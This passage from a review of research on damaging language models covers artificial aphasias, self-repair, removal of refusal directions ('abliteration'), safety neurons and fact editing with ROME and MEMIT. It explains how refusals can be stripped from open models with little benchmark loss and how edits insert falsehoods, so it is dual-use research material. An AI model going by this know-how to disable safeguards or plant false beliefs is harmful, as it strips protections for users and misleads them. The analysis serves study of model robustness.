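On average, lesions reduced accuracy by 25.9% in the targeted domain and 2.5% in the others. The effect ran in both directions, as a double dissociation requires. Language lesions caused grammatical errors but mostly spared reasoning, while physical-reasoning lesions led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The objection to zero-ablation is weak here, because the main experiment replaced activations with ones from real inputs, and using zeros or averages gave similar results. In GPT-2, which performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, lesions separated language from the other domains but did not separate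 the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

Some tasks within a domain are closely related, which presumably improves the within-domain figures. For example, the language set has several versions of one agreement rule, and the arithmetic set has problems in both digits and words. The lesions were also far from complete, since a 7.9% drop in social reasoning is mild and even a 32% drop leaves much of the ability in place. Someone trying to delete a capacity would need a much larger effect, and the side effects might grow with it.

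The evidence for a single language network looks weaker in smaller models. Hanna and colleagues searched five models, with two to eight billion parameters, for the circuits behind ten tasks. A circuit here is a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when everything outside it receives activations from a different input. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, which removing it cannot do. If the models had a single language network, the circuits for grammar and word-meaning tasks should have overlapped heavily. Their median overlap was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 between those tasks and tasks such as recalling capitals.

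The same circuits looked more separate when the team ran each one on another circuit's task. On a scale where 1 means full performance, the median score was 0.11 between two grammar or word-meaning tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between one of those and a reasoning or knowledge task. So two circuits can do some of the same work with mostly different connections. This complicates the idea of a region, because cutting the parts one task uses may leave others that can do something similar.

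### Artificial aphasias

Roll and colleagues asked whether damaged models fail in the same ways as people with brain damage. They zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each, and collected 112,426 responses from 2,528 of these lesions. A language model checked the responses for symptoms of aphasia, and the team compared the responses with 6,000 from AphasiaBank, a database of speech from people with and without aphasia.

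Every symptom tested for appeared somewhere, but the proportions differed greatly between people and models. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human responses and 0.3% of the models' responses. The models got stuck in repetition 43.4% of the time, against 10.9% for people. In a smaller set with expert ratings, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classic syndrome, while none of the 255 model samples did. Replacing weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results, so setting them to zero probably didn't cause the difference.

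A targeted search can produce something closer to a human syndrome. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that switched off attention heads until a classifier, trained partly on patients' speech, labelled the output as the intended type of aphasia. In Broca's aphasia speech is halting and ungrammatical, and in Wernicke's it is fluent but makes little sense. Across 11 models the search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts, and in the rest the output was scrambled in ways no patient's speech is. With 101 heads switched off, one Llama model could no longer tell the story of Cinderella, though it still answered that it knew the story.

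These lesions were less specific than they first appeared. The Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. When the lesioned models answered other prompts, their language was usually still damaged, but the classifier found the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. The search had found heads whose loss made one particular story sound like Broca's aphasia, but it had not found the part of the model that handles grammar.

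Steering did better on this test. The researchers took the difference of means between patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts and added the resulting direction to an intact model. On new prompts, the classifier labelled 67 of 153 steered answers as the intended type, compared with 1 of 139 answers from lesioned versions of the same models. The Broca and Wernicke directions were very similar, with typical overlaps of 0.79 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical. Steering therefore added mostly general impairment, with a small component specific to each type.

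Fridriksson and colleagues compared a damaged AI model with stroke patients more directly. They fitted a statistical model that uses the kinds of errors a patient makes to predict where the patient's brain is damaged. They then added noise to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter AI model, gave it the same naming and sentence-completion tests, and used its errors to predict where a patient who made the same errors would have brain damage. For each of about 4,200 damaged versions, they compared this prediction with the actual damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar.

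The match was better than for randomly chosen patients in 67% of the naming conditions and 68% of the sentence-completion conditions, but the average improvement in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences. It is also unclear how much can be learned about the language model from this result, because the statistical model had learned from the same patients. Almost any human-looking set of errors might lead it to predict the damage found in patients who made similar errors. The comparison can show that a language model's errors resemble a patient's, but not that the model has anything like the damaged brain area.

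The two projects also had different results on depth. Roll and colleagues found that early layers mattered most, while Fridriksson and colleagues found them fairly robust to damage. The projects used different models, types of damage and tests, so neither result is necessarily wrong, but findings about which layers matter evidently depend on the researchers' methods.

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) lesioned six models that handle English, Chinese and French. They identified weights that mattered for all three languages and others that mattered mainly for one, and zeroed the top 1% of each group. Then they tested how well the models' activations predicted brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Zeroing the shared weights reduced the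 correlation between predictions and scans by 60%, far more than zeroing random weights.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. In one model, the shared lesion raised perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. This is far more than its vocabulary size, so the model did worse than random guessing. Its activations would probably have predicted almost anything less well after the lesion. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing lesions that cause equal overall damage.

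The lesions for single languages are more informative. They left the models working and weakened predictions of brain activity most for speakers of the matching language. Lesioning English or French also affected predictions for speakers of the other more than for Chinese speakers. The models therefore seem to have a large shared core and smaller, partly overlapping specialisations, and only the specialisations can be removed without severely damaging the rest.

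### Self-repair and the microprocessor

A lesion can also make a part look *less* important than it is. Suppose an early attention head adds 3 points to the score for "Seattle", and a later head adds nothing because the answer is already prominent in the stream. If a researcher removes the early head, the later one receives a stream without the answer and may now add 2 points itself. The score then falls by only 1:

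measured drop = contribution of the removed part − compensation by later parts

Researchers call this self-repair. Unlike recovery after a stroke, it involves no learning and happens within a single run, because later layers compute their output from whatever they receive. Parts that normally suppress an answer can also compensate by suppressing it less when it is weaker. To measure the full contribution of 3, researchers can keep the later parts at their original activations or remove both heads together.

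Roll and colleagues found that damaging a single layer of a seven-billion-parameter model caused no detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers at once did. Self-repair could explain this, but so could spare capacity that was already in use. In either case, removing one located part of a large model may achieve very little. Models can apparently withstand a lot of damage in most places, but very little in a few. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* cites other work in which the loss of a few critical neurons reduced a model's output to repetitive noise.

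Even a perfect lesion can mislead researchers about what the removed part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a classic computer chip that engineers already understood completely. They simulated the chip running three video games and removed one transistor at a time. Some removals stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. But transistors perform simple operations that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" just because that game can't run without it and the other two can.

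This is a serious warning for anyone who wants to explain how a model works. It is less reassuring about tampering, because removing the transistor did disable *Donkey Kong*, and a saboteur would not need to know why. The difficulty for the saboteur is that the transistor looked selective in a test of three games, and another game might also have needed it.

### What is different about damaging a model

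A stroke destroys whatever tissue the affected blood vessels supply, whereas an edit to a model can change a thousand scattered weights and none of their neighbours. Lesions in a model can therefore be much finer than in any patient, but how selectively they remove a capacity depends on how accurately it has been located.

Anyone who kept the original file can also completely reverse a model lesion. Repairing a damaged copy without the original is much harder. In the aphasia experiments, removing the direction matching a lesion from the activations stopped the targeted impairment in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the resulting answers were scrambled. Removing random directions stopped the impairment almost as often, so the procedure mostly broke the answers in a new way.

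Experiments on a model can be repeated without limit, because each attempt can start from an identical, undamaged copy. Fridriksson and colleagues had usable naming data from 214 patients, collected over years, while a program can make and test thousands of lesions and keep the best one. This is probably the biggest practical advantage that someone altering a model has over a neurologist. But testing so many lesions also makes it easy to find some that only appear to work, such as the lesions that worked on one story and failed on nearly every other prompt.

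Finally, a researcher can target a direction, which is a pattern spread over thousands of neurons, with no single location in the network. No stroke or scalpel could remove such a pattern while leaving each of those neurons working. The steering results suggest that directions can generalise better than sets of heads, but those experiments mainly added a direction, which is weaker evidence that the model needs it than removing it would be. Researchers therefore have to test separately for each behaviour, including refusal, whether removing a direction can cleanly delete that behaviour.

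## Can a model's refusals be removed without damaging the rest?

Researchers have studied refusal more closely than any other behaviour as a possible selective deficit in language models. A malicious user would want this deficit because it would leave a model that answers every request and is otherwise as capable as before.

The central result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The team studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, as in the French example earlier. They did this at different places in the model, which gave many candidate directions, and kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests. They called it the refusal direction.

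### Taking the direction out and putting it in

The team gave each model 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them, and removing the refusal direction from the activations made refusals much rarer. Llama-3 8B's refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of its answers that a separate classifier rated as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

They then added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models refused requests they would normally answer. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

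Removing the direction stopped most refusals, so the models needed it to refuse. If it had only accompanied refusal, removing it would have changed nothing. But a part can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it, just as a lamp needs the main fuse of the house. Adding the direction helps with this problem, because a model has no reason to refuse a question about yoga. If it refuses one after the addition, the direction is sufficient to trigger refusal.

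Both claims have exceptions. On another benchmark, the altered Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests, but to only 22.6% when the developer's written safety instructions accompanied each request, so it apparently had another way to decline. Adding the refusal direction is also less effective at causing refusals in languages that are rare in the training data. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), adding the English refusal direction cut the share of harmful requests that a model answered from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

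Anyone who has the weights can make the removal permanent with an equivalent edit to them, and users call the result an "abliterated" model.

### What the benchmarks show

Arditi and colleagues ran the original and permanently altered versions of all 13 models through six standard tests. The table shows five of the models' scores on three of the tests, with the score before the alteration first.

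| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

Except on TruthfulQA, every score stayed within the 99% confidence interval of the original in all models but Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. This was much less damage to other abilities than most of the lesions in the previous section caused. One reason is that the activations for harmless requests contain little of the refusal direction, so removing it barely changes them. Subtracting a fixed amount of the direction everywhere reduced refusals about as much, but made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary answers.

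Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all 13 models, by about 3 points on average. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where correcting the user is close to declining to answer. One asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B answered that there is no conclusive evidence that UFOs are alien ships. The altered version called it "the eternal question" and suggested motives for a cover-up.

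Some of this loss came from an imprecise choice of direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained a direction with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests. Removing it lowered seven models' TruthfulQA scores by 40% less, on average, than removing the difference-of-means direction. All seven still scored below their unaltered versions, so refusing and correcting may overlap to some extent inside the models.

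Some other attempts at removal have done more damage. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) found mostly small changes across several methods, but one combination of method and model lost 18.81 points on the school mathematics test, where the usual standard error is about 1.3. People who alter models often check for damage by measuring how much the first token of the answer changes. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that keeping this change small did not limit the loss of ability. A claim that removing refusals left a model's other abilities intact therefore needs evidence from that particular altered model.

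### Side effects where there is nothing to refuse

Benchmarks of this kind measure whether a model gets answers right, so they could easily miss a change in how cautious or optimistic it is. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for such changes in a task that draws no refusals.

Fafuła tested two open models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from the Chinese Qwen family, each in its original form and in an abliterated form published by a third party. The models predicted whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the coming week, given a fixed set of analysts' notes and a debate between the analysts. Each of the four versions made five predictions per company per week for 60 companies over 18 weeks, or 21,600 predictions in total. The original models never refused, so any difference between the original and abliterated versions had to be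 a side effect of abliteration.

The abliterated models predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Both also used fewer words expressing doubt when asked to argue against their own decision. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest change was in how often Qwen chose a time horizon of one week, which fell from about 95% of the time to about 55%.

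None of the four versions had any skill at picking shares, and the market rose over the period, so extra optimism was not necessarily a mistake. The important finding is that the versions made different decisions from the same evidence. Only the optimism result confirmed a prediction that Fafuła had registered in advance. The list of doubt words was drawn up after the data had been collected.

The experiment also didn't include a control version of each model with an unrelated direction removed, so it is hard to tell whether the optimism comes from losing refusal in particular or from any edit of similar size. Comparing the original and altered files is also easy to get wrong. Fafuła had to discard one full set of results after discovering that the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated formatting file, which garbled its instructions.

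Removing refusals can therefore look selective on ordinary benchmarks and still change behaviour unrelated to harmful requests. A few points of optimism about Polish shares hardly matter to someone seeking harmful answers, but they could matter to a business that uses an abliterated model because it is less likely to refuse legitimate work.

### One direction or several?

Researchers disagree about how simple refusal is inside the model. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions in the same model, and also whole cones of them. A cone here is the set of directions made by mixing a few basic ones in amounts that are zero or positive:

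r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … , with every λ ≥ 0

If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), then (0.6, 0.8) is in the cone and (0.6, −0.8) is not. Every direction in the identified cones controlled refusal.

Some of these directions could have been different descriptions of the same mechanism. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other because later layers are nonlinear. The team therefore applied a stricter test: removing either direction must not change how strongly the model represents the other at any later layer. They found directions that passed this test and still controlled refusal.

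A model could have several independent refusal mechanisms and still lose its refusals when someone removes one direction. This would happen if the model refused only when two signals were both strong. Removing either signal would stop the refusal, so each would look like "the" refusal direction. If either signal could trigger a refusal alone, removing one would achieve little, as with the two routes to "Seattle" in the patching example. Removing a single direction does work, which suggests that refusal is often closer to the case where both signals are needed. Additional mechanisms of that kind would make refusal more complicated but no harder to remove.

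Models also refuse for many reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests too vague to answer and requests for things the model could not do. The overlap between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical, and some pairs were close to right angles. Yet adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

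Removing a refusal direction affected the categories more selectively than adding one did. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the vague or impossible requests. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly. Removing the safety direction therefore comes closer to disabling only the safeguards, because broader suppression can also stop a model from saying that it cannot do something.

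Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions it takes to both remove and add refusal reliably. They increased the number from one to five and looked for the point where more directions stopped helping. One was enough for refusals that come from safety training. Even five did not give reliable control over general refusals, which they produced by instructing a model to turn down every request. In the smaller of their two models, removing three or more directions also began to make the answers incoherent.

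Much of the dispute therefore comes from researchers asking different questions. Young points out that even if a model represents refusal in several dimensions, it doesn't follow that someone must remove several to stop it. The evidence suggests that models represent refusal in several directions, but that removing one is usually enough to disable safety refusals.

It is unclear how well this will hold for future models. Young compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open models, using 972 harmful requests that had not been used to make the alterations. After direction-based removal, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older one's to 37 points higher. The result depended on the pair of models, the method and the effort allowed, so newer models were not consistently more resistant. Arditi and colleagues had warned that their finding might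 not extend to larger or proprietary models.

### Knowing that a request is harmful

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could represent the harmfulness of a request rather than the model's inclination to refuse it. Arditi and colleagues left this question open. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to distinguish the two.

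Zhao and colleagues studied harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but just before its reply began, they resembled those for requests it accepted. This suggests that the model represents harm at one point and its decision whether to refuse slightly later. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were also almost unrelated, with an overlap of about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to the group's slides.

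Their best evidence is a test that sets the harmfulness direction against the refusal direction. They gave the model a request, such as making a cake, and told it to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model normally replies "No" to the cake request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", as though the model now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". If both directions had represented harmfulness, adding either one should have produced "Certainly".

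A model that has lost its refusals may therefore still recognise what it is being asked to do, as the fine-tuned models described earlier did. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a consistent result for OLMo-3, an open model. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but changed the model's scores for moral judgement by only 0.02. Because the model refused so few requests to begin with, this was not a demanding test of removal, but it is reasonable evidence that the moral judgement survived.

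Reblitz-Richardson also tested what OLMo-3's refusals depend on by copying parts of its moral representations from one request to another. The refusals depended on a narrow signal of harm, and not on most of what the model used to judge right and wrong. Llama's refusals drew on broader moral content, so the OLMo-3 result does not hold for all models.

### Safety neurons

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that produce safe behaviour. They compared three models before and after safety training and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed. Then they ran the version of each model without safety training and, as it wrote each token, replaced the top-ranked neurons' activations with those from the safety-trained version.

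Doing this for about 20,000 neurons, roughly 5% of the total, restored over 90% of the safety-trained version's performance on an automatic safety score. Doing the same for an equal number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The chosen neurons also improved safety on three other collections of harmful requests, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

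This shows that the neurons are sufficient for the safe behaviour, but not that a model would lose it without them. Switching them off might also make the model less helpful, because many of the same neurons were important for helpfulness, though with different patterns of activation. The neurons for reasoning were distinct.

Disabling refusals may take far fewer neurons. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that interfering with one suitable neuron largely disabled refusals in seven open models. This is compatible with the 5% figure, because Chen and colleagues were building safe behaviour in a model that lacked it. That presumably takes many parts, even though disrupting one can be enough to break the behaviour. It would therefore be wrong to say that refusal resides in that one neuron.

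### What exists before safety training

Kazemi and colleagues also looked at base models, which have completed the first stage of training but not the later stages that make them assistants. In the four they could check, the neurons they had identified already responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues found something similar for the refusal direction in four base models, and proposed that safety training repurposes an existing representation.

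Other evidence suggests that later training builds more of the mechanism. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models refuse some harmful requests, but that later training changes the refusal direction, and a direction taken from the base model has limited effect on the finished one. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson measured an overlap of only 0.155 between the base and finished models' refusal directions, an angle of about 81 degrees. Unrelated directions would typically overlap by about 0.01, or up to 0.07 if they shared the general shape of the model's activations, so the base model had a weak precursor of the final direction. This precursor did not move closer to the final direction during the last stage of the base model's training.

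The findings are easier to reconcile if the base model mainly contributes the ability to recognize harm. Two directions can both separate harmful requests from harmless ones even when they are 81 degrees apart. A neuron or direction that responds to harm in the base model could become part of refusal when later training connects it to declining, much as Lindsey and colleagues suggested for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Removing refusal would then mainly undo that connection.

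### Willingness and ability

A model that stops refusing may not give a useful answer. One altered Gemma model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, listed baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, the ingredients of a bath bomb. Counting refusals alone would score this as a success for the attacker. Arditi and colleagues used a second classifier for harmful content partly because of such cases, but an answer that sounds harmful can still be wrong.

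Refusal can also hide knowledge that a model has. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that models correctly answered many multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects but refused the same questions when the options were removed. Choosing a letter seems to bypass the process that normally leads to refusal. A good multiple-choice score is therefore evidence of knowledge, but a poor guide to whether the model would share it in an ordinary conversation.

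Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, separated willingness from ability by altering coding models of three sizes from one family. The models had to rewrite safe programs to include a well-known security flaw. Such programs could help train software that detects these flaws. Automatic tools checked the results, and two of the researchers reviewed every program the tools flagged.

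| Model size | Refusals before removal | Refusals after | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | almost none | about zero | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 5% or 73%, depending on the set of programs | about zero | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | about zero | 88–97% |

Removing refusal greatly affected the largest model, which had refused every request but could do the task nearly every time. It could do little for the smallest model, which had rarely refused and often failed at the task. More than 93% of the altered models' programs were still valid code, so the alteration probably didn't cause the smallest model's failures. However, the flaw the models were asked to introduce is simple and well known, and the request described how to introduce it, so a model that succeeds at this task could still fail at an attack that requires original work.

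*Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) tested small models, with at most three billion parameters, on legitimate security work such as repairing vulnerable code. Removing the refusal direction raised the average score on these tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, while the share of separate misuse requests that the models answered rose from 0.10 to 0.47. Further training on security tasks raised the score to 0.87, with misuse compliance at 0.13, so the low scores had come mostly from a lack of skill rather than from refusals.

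The misuse figures come from only ten test requests. Puzzlingly, compliance with misuse requests stayed at its original level when Isaac and Gervais removed four directions instead of one. The exact numbers probably matter less than the gap between the model's willingness to comply and its skill.

Both studies used models far smaller than the best open ones. The results from Carleo and colleagues suggest that refusals withhold more as models become more capable. An attacker who removes refusals from a weak model may get little more than confident wrong answers, but the same change to a strong model could expose any dangerous knowledge it already has.

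## Can facts be rewritten or hidden behaviour planted?

Model editing makes a small, calculated change to a model's weights to replace one of its answers with another, whereas removing refusals takes a behaviour away. Developers would like to use editing to correct outdated facts without retraining, but the same kind of change can insert a falsehood.

Much of this work started with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran causal tracing on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On average, the feed-forward parts of the middle layers affected the model's answer most strongly at the last token of the subject's name, such as the end of "Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of". The researchers proposed that these layers look up facts about the subject, and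 tested this by changing what one of them returned.

### A layer as a memory

The second half of a feed-forward layer multiplies the neurons' activations by a table of weights, W. ROME treats this table as a memory. The list of activations is a key k, which identifies the subject, and the output Wk is a value, which carries facts about that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, a researcher needs a new table W′ that returns a new value v for the Space Needle's key and changes the values for other keys as little as possible.

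To get the key, the researcher runs the model on the subject's name after various snippets of random text and averages the activations. To get the new value, an algorithm searches for an output that makes the model answer "Paris". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. A formula then gives the new table in one step:

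W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the new value and the one the layer returns now. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a table whose rows are all multiples of one list, which is what "rank one" means. C, which equals KKᵀ, describes the keys that the edit should protect. The columns of K are keys from other text, and Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia.

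Suppose W and C are both the identity, so that W returns every key unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2). The gap is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2). The denominator is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 2). The update has rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0), and adding it to W gives W′, with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). W′ maps k to v and leaves (0, 1) unchanged.

The edit does change the outputs for keys that resemble k. The key (0.6, 0.8) used to return itself and now returns (0, 2). C is meant to limit this damage. Suppose the keys in ordinary text are (1, 1) and (1, 0). C then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), C⁻¹k is (1, −1), and W′ has rows (0, 1) and (2, −1). W′ still maps (1, 0) to (0, 2), but now it also maps (1, 1) to itself, although that key overlaps with k. The output for (0, 1) does change, but ordinary text in this example never produces that key. A real layer handles far too many keys to preserve every output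 exactly, so the formula only minimizes the total squared error.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL as percentages. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one.

| Method | False answer preferred | Still preferred when reworded | True answer still preferred for similar subjects |
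|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning either spread the falsehood to other subjects or failed to apply it to new wordings, and ROME mostly avoided both problems. But ROME changes only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model edited to give a new location for the Space Needle may still name it as Seattle's landmark. The team's successor method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in one batch.

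### Where a fact is and where to change it

ROME's success seems to show that causal tracing had found where the facts were stored. Hase and colleagues tested this in GPT-J, one fact at a time. If location mattered for editing, each fact should have been easiest to edit at the layers where tracing located it.

Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At the layer that ROME edits by default, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

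The 94.7% figure should be read with care because ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation among the others to explain. But the finding also held for reworded prompts, a second model and other editing methods. Hase and colleagues also changed the task to give tracing a better chance. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and training the model to recover the right answer from the same kind of noisy input that tracing uses, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

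They suggest that an edit can override a fact without removing it. Suppose several layers together add 3 points to the score for "Seattle". If an edit to a different layer adds 10 points for "Paris", the model will answer "Paris", even though the original 3 points are still there. Causal tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, but this doesn't determine where someone should intervene to change the answer.

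Tracing is still useful on average, since it led researchers to the feed-forward layers and the end of the subject's name, where edits tend to work best. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers with higher average tracing effects also gave better edits. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same broad region in models that fill in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right, although the best layers to edit only partly matched the traced ones. These results are averages over many facts, so they are compatible with what Hase and colleagues found for single facts.

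Tracing a single fact can lead to different layers depending on the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third.

The best layer to edit seems to depend mainly on the model. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared using one fixed layer for every fact with choosing the best layer for each. On one set of facts in a Llama 2 model, the fixed layer scored 96.7% and the separate choices scored 96.9%. The gap was wider for biographical text in a Gemma 3 model, at 85.4% against 93.0%, but the layer chosen by causal tracing scored only 68.2%. A quick estimate from gradients usually picked a better layer than causal tracing, though tracing still did better than picking at random.

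Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit shows that a behaviour has a location. They used a probe to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the likely site of truthfulness. A simple steering edit to those heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often had no noticeable effect. Despite this apparently strong evidence for the location, random sets of heads did as well as the selected set when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each. The random sets also did about as well as training without any restriction to particular heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were just as effective, and the probe had rated none of those five highly.

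The need to locate facts therefore limits tampering less than the comparison with lesions suggests. Someone who wants to overwrite an answer needs a layer where changes take effect, and can find one by trial and error. A better map of where facts are would not necessarily make such edits easier, and keeping the map secret would not prevent them.

Interpretability is still relevant to editing. ROME came from the idea that a feed-forward layer works like a memory, which is a claim about mechanism. Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably improve editing eventually, and they note that any improvement could help people insert harmful beliefs. Their experiments covered only short English statements in two fairly small models.

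### How well edits hold up

The early success rates were too high. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that models had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked the questions again under realistic conditions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* reports that six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average in a Llama 2 model, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

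The usual tests help the model. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with another name, the software substitutes the correct beginning before the model predicts the next token. It also cuts off the reply at the length of the correct answer, which hides any later errors. Without this help, ROME did better than most methods, scoring 58.5% in Llama 2 and 69.1% in Llama 3. But a method based on fine-tuning scored 61.1% and 56.0%, so ROME had no consistent advantage over it.

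Even an edit that passes testing may be shallow. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to give an actress's mother tongue as English instead of French, then tried the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The edited models often still answered "English", which contradicts the edit. On one set of facts, a Llama 3 model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts and 69.4% of negated ones.

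Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they say that every method they tested collapses on every dataset. On another dataset, the same model gave the new answer to only 6.2% of negated prompts. They also made 2,000 edits to each model, so some of the weakness may come from the number of edits. Their true-or-false test is stronger evidence. A Qwen model produced the new answer 93.4% of the time when completing a sentence, but judged the same statement true only 37.3% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the model apparently tended to reject statements that it would produce when completing a sentence. This is what one would expect if the edit had overridden the old fact without replacing it.

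Edits also disturb related facts, which researchers call ripple effects. If a footballer changes clubs, the model should update the player's league but not their birthplace. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that, averaged over typical methods, about 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did, and about 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

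The formula suggests that this happens because ROME's key comes from the subject's name, so other questions about the same subject will use nearly the same key and receive the new value too. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes a less visible ripple effect on facts that seem unrelated but have similar representations inside the model. Most tests would miss it because, as *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out, they check only a list of related facts drawn up in advance.

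Making edits one after another increases the damage. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), both MEMIT and a newer method designed to preserve earlier knowledge failed after 2,000 successive edits, while inserting 10,000 facts in a single batch still worked. The paper attributes this to how far the weights drift, which grows in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier ones, but only logarithmically if it takes them into account.

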